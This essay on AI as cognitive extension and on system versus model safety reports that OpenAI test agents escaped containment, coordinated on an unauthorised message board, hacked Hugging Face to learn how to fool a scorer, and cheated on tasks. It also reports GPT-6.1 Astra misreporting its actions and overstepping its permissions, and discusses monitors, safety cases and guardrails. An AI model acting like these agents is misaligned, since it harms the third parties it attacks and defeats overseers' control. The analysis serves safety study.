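For learners, a tool that gives hints is better than one that gives answers, at least on the Turkish results, although the students given hints did no better in the exam than those who had used books. Warning people about a writing assistant's bias seems to be a poor remedy. Holding back suggestions until writers have written down their own view might help, because they would have searched their memory first, but this still needs testing.

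The evidence for feedback is better. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other participants. They still solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles when the chatbot's answers were wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they had to work alone. Because they received the money and the feedback together, we can't tell which helped.

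At work, usually nobody knows the right answer in time to give such feedback. An employer can get around this by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. A hospital could occasionally show its doctors an old scan with a wrong AI diagnosis and tell them afterwards whether they caught the mistake. This would give the doctors practice in checking and show the hospital how well they do it.

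Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that developers make it possible to remove an extender without disabling its user. They also think certifiers should pay particular attention to what happens when an extender changes or stops working. Somebody has to decide how low S2 may safely fall, and then test whether it stays above that level. A tourist with a navigation app only needs to be able to ask for directions. An endoscopist should be able to find about as many growths without AI as she could before she started using it, because the system may fail on a day when she has patients.

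Hospitals can test this by having doctors go back to working without AI, as the Norwegian trial did for hundreds of examinations. Regular days without AI might also preserve the skill, but the trial had no such days while AI was in use, so it doesn't show how many would be enough. Practice can't help everyone. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and won't recover his memory by leaving his notebook at home once a week, so he needs a second copy in case he loses it.

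## What the framing implies for the safety of systems that act by themselves

A hospital can prepare for an AI system that stops working. It is harder to prepare for one that keeps working, but towards something nobody asked for. Archer and Wiltsche think the way to prevent such harm is to engineer and govern what surrounds the model. The argument in their Microsoft essay goes roughly like this:

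1. A language model extends patterns in human language and has no experience of the world to correct it.
2. So it has no human-like intentions, and it can't take responsibility for what it produces.
3. The most immediate risks therefore come from how people use it. They may believe its persuasive errors, automate bad decisions on a large scale, or put it in a badly governed environment where it can carry out harmful actions.
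4. So safety depends mainly on the harness, on evaluation and on human oversight.

Archer and Wiltsche describe this as a shift from model safety to system safety. They think better models will still need harnesses, because the need comes from what language models are. They also think people who fear a "rogue superintelligence" and people who see hardly any risk both misunderstand current systems.

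Most of the practical advice is good whether or not the theory behind it is true. For example, an agent without permission to delete messages can't easily empty a shared mailbox. The argument is weakest in moving from step 2 to step 3. If models have no human-like intentions, then those intentions are not the source of the danger, but a model might still pursue a goal in some other way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

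In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than in its public products, to find out what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents should have had no internet access and no contact with agents working on other tasks. Some agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents.

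Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that one agent had set up without permission. About 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

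OpenAI had mistakenly given many of these agents impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

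Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers and might not have considered this cheating. The transcripts investigators published in August make that hard to believe. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then reminded itself that it still needed a solution. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few declined, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

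### Bad containment or bad aims

Archer and Wiltsche could fairly say that they warned about this, since OpenAI had put capable models in a badly governed environment. The company had programs that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions.

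People also missed chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

This evidence for the containment reading comes largely from OpenAI, which tested and improved its monitors after it knew what to look for. The independent investigators agreed not to assess the safeguards, so they did not confirm these figures. But someone could probably have caught 1,200 agents sending one another 70,000 messages.

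OpenAI's report also supports a second reading, in which the agents pursued aims that no person had set. The company says they took "dangerous actions that no human directed", and it blames both the agents' aims and its own safeguards. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected whatever access or information might help the group. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced them.

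OpenAI chose to reward models for passing tests, so in a sense these aims came from people. But a school that pays teachers by exam results may find that some alter their pupils' answers, which serves no purpose of the school's even though the school chose the incentive. Likewise, OpenAI had no use for faked scores and had not asked for the group's projects, so the agents were poor examples of instruments carrying out someone's purposes. They were not part of anyone's mind either, because nobody was thinking with them. Their origin in human writing also doesn't explain why they attacked this particular company that week.

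Calling the environment badly governed explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to. OpenAI could have left a pocket calculator in the same environment for a year without any harm, because it wouldn't have tried to get out. It makes sense to fix the environment's security, but the security failure doesn't show that the agents had no goals.

The two readings are compatible, since the attack needed both the aims and the gaps in containment, but they differ over what a harness has to withstand. Unlike worn brakes, agents can look for ways past it. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a one in a thousand chance of success. A fault that tests the barrier once is unlikely to get through. But if agents make a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and agents that share what they learn can then all use the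 same gap. OpenAI's engineers had rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, wiping the message board, and the agents had a new board the same day.

The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* says that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions begin when delegation becomes loss of control. The Hugging Face attack seems to have been such a loss of control, at least for several days, though OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it understood what was happening.

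### Having intentions and pursuing goals

Archer and Wiltsche may be right that models have no human-like intentions, but whether a system reliably pursues a goal is a separate question. Someone who resolves every January to learn Portuguese and gives up every February has an intention but does not reliably pursue it. A heat-seeking missile has no intentions, but it turns when its target turns, and its lack of intentions does not make the pilot it is chasing any safer.

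A system reliably pursues a goal to the extent that it reaches much the same result from different starting points and finds another route when one is blocked. We can test for this by blocking a route and watching what the system does, without deciding whether it has beliefs or experiences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argued in 1971 that the best way to predict a good chess computer is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, whatever is happening inside it.

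By this test, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a goal. When they had no internet access, they found a way to get it, and when they decided that the right answer would not be enough, they tried to fool the scorer. They were not perfectly consistent, since some ignored the others' requests to pause or interfered with their work. The check they were worried about also did not exist, but a system can do a lot of damage while pursuing a goal based on a mistake.

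Harm of this kind therefore requires a system that persistently pursues something people don't want and has the ability and opportunity to get it. It doesn't require malice or intentions in the full human sense. These still matter to whether an agent could ever deserve blame, but people can decide whether to connect it to the internet without answering that question.

This also weakens an older reason for not worrying. Jaeger (2023) argued that living things have to cope with ill-defined problems, while algorithms exist in a small world where every problem is well-defined. He concluded that real agency in artificial systems is extremely unlikely, and that discussion should concentrate on existing narrow AI. His claim about agency could be true of the Hugging Face attackers, which had no bodies to keep alive and got their original tasks from people. But his advice to concentrate on narrow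 AI doesn't follow, because it assumes that a system without real agency won't pursue goals dangerously.

People at AI companies disagree about how reassuring AI's human origins are. Archer takes comfort from them, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave his September essay a much less reassuring title, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), and one section is about intellect "we don't fully understand". Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate* quotes his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment here means getting a model to act as people intend. Pachocki's warning is about how well developers can predict and correct their models, so it does not depend on whether "alien" or "mind" is the right word.

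### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases

With GPT-6.1 Astra, the trouble lay more clearly in the model itself. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

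Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance the two. This is plausible, because an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is useful unless the obstacle is a limit someone set on purpose. Neither report says how often the model overstepped, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was.

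Withholding a model is the kind of human governance that Archer and Wiltsche recommend, but OpenAI withheld this one because of how it behaved, and did not claim that a better harness would make it fit for release. The inaccurate reports are especially awkward for an argument that relies on human oversight, because a supervisor who can't watch every action depends on the agent's account of its work. Engineers can record the actions separately, but then a person, or more likely another program, has to review the records.

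OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. Safety cases are useful because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. OpenAI admits that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

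The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines under three headings:

- Alignment training: developers should remove flawed tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that try to exploit the test environment.
- Containment: they should strengthen the isolated environments where models run, and have models attack these environments first to find the gaps.
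- Monitoring: they should watch for misaligned actions as they happen, pause the run automatically when something goes wrong, and keep records that agents can't alter.

Containment and monitoring fit the system-safety argument well. Alignment training doesn't, because its purpose is to change what the model tends to do. Archer and Wiltsche might answer that training is also the builders' work, and they would be right that the builders are responsible for it. But system safety would then include model safety, so there would no longer be a contrast between the two.

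The human-origin claim is most useful for monitoring. A person or a program can read a model's reasoning because the model learned to reason in human language. This advantage might not last. If an automatic scorer in training can see the reasoning and penalises signs of cheating in it, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down. The guidelines therefore recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automatic scorers entirely.

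The guidelines cover only training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to systems in use and said that the Hugging Face incident showed why developers should not rely on isolation alone. The approach relies more on isolation during training, when nobody yet knows how well a model is aligned, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to people's computers. The same post lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models OpenAI is holding back. OpenAI's safety group may review its decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. That is better than no review, but a nuclear plant's operator also has to satisfy an outside regulator.

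### Tools instead of agents

If much of the danger comes from systems that pursue goals by themselves, developers could try to build AI that doesn't do this. "Extension" would then be a design aim that only some systems meet, rather than a description of all AI.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something like this in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" (2012). The institute was a small research organisation that feared a powerful AI agent might destroy humanity. Karnofsky asked why anyone would build an agent rather than a tool. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Both agents and tools use data to calculate which action would best achieve a given result. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only reports it to a person, along with its likely consequences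 and some alternatives.

This works well when people can judge the answer, as when a driver can see that a route goes through a flooded street. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied that the plans of a very capable AI might have consequences far too complicated for people to check. The program would also have to select which consequences to mention, which would require a good model of what people care about. If a tool recommended a new design for a national power grid, the engineers might approve it because the summary looked good, and the result could be much the same as if an agent had built it.

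The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016). He argued that even if tools are safer, people will keep turning them into agents, for two reasons. First, a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a trading firm that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. Second, agents are better at thinking as well as acting, because a system that can choose which experiment to run, which document to read, or how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that waits for people to supply the data.

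thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, makes a similar prediction about systems that developers deliberately build as "mere tools". Competitors will offer more autonomy, users will undo the restrictions, and people will drop out of the loop once they no longer contribute to it.

So far, events have supported Gwern's view. Coding assistants that once suggested a line of code now run for hours, and OpenAI's researchers manage several agents each. Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic, which sells agents, in 2025. But commercial pressure doesn't always decide the outcome. Airlines would save money by flying with one pilot, but regulators still require two. OpenAI gave up an October launch because its model didn't stay within its permissions. Tools also remain a sensible choice for many jobs, even if no one can persuade the whole industry to build only tools.

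### Scientist AI

Machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea in "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would keep several theories when the evidence did not show which was right, so it should be less likely to be confidently wrong.

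An ordinary language model trained on many enthusiastic posts about a herbal remedy learns to write similar posts. Scientist AI would instead consider possible explanations for the posts, such as that the remedy works or that the people selling it wrote them.

Bengio and colleagues suggest two main uses for the system, helping scientists with research and acting as a guardrail for other companies' agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and block the action if that probability was too high. A competent guardrail would probably catch an agent about to attack another company's servers.

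Someone could turn such a system into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly query it for the action that would most probably achieve some result, and then perform that action. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that their design would prevent misuse, so laws and security would have to do that. The guardrail also has to analyze an agent's plans well enough to detect the harm in them, which becomes harder as agents improve. And it can't help if a company switches it off to find out what its models can do, as OpenAI did with some of its own safeguards.

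In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea. It is still a research programme. The guardrail seems to be the part companies are most likely to adopt soon, because they could use it without giving up their agents.

### Merging with the machine

Elon Musk and Sam Altman have proposed a more literal kind of extension. In a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", Altman wrote that merging with AI was probably humanity's best outcome, because people would otherwise end up in conflict with it or fall behind it. Musk has argued since about the same time that phones already make people partly machine, but that people exchange information with them far too slowly. He thinks a fast connection to the brain would let AI serve the human will more directly. Such a connection would be an attempt to engineer AI into an actual part of the mind.

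A faster connection would not determine which side directs the other. The man who steers his wheelchair through a brain interface has a very direct connection to it, but the wheelchair can still turn without him. If an AI system did nearly all the thinking in a merged pair, the human might contribute little more than approval. Altman's own examples of merging are unlikely to reassure people who worry about losing control to machines. He wrote that the merge had already begun, because phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel.

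Merging people with AI through brain implants would not make unattended agents safer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have been no safer if every researcher at OpenAI had had an implant, unless the implants had led the researchers to read 70,000 messages.

Brain-computer interfaces are at an early stage. By early 2026, Musk's company Neuralink had implanted its device in about twenty people, most of them paralysed, and they use it mainly to control computers. Altman co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, which hopes to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. It announced about 250 million dollars of funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. For now, such devices mostly replace a mouse or a keyboard. That greatly helps someone who can't move her hands, but she still has to decide whether to believe what she reads on the screen.
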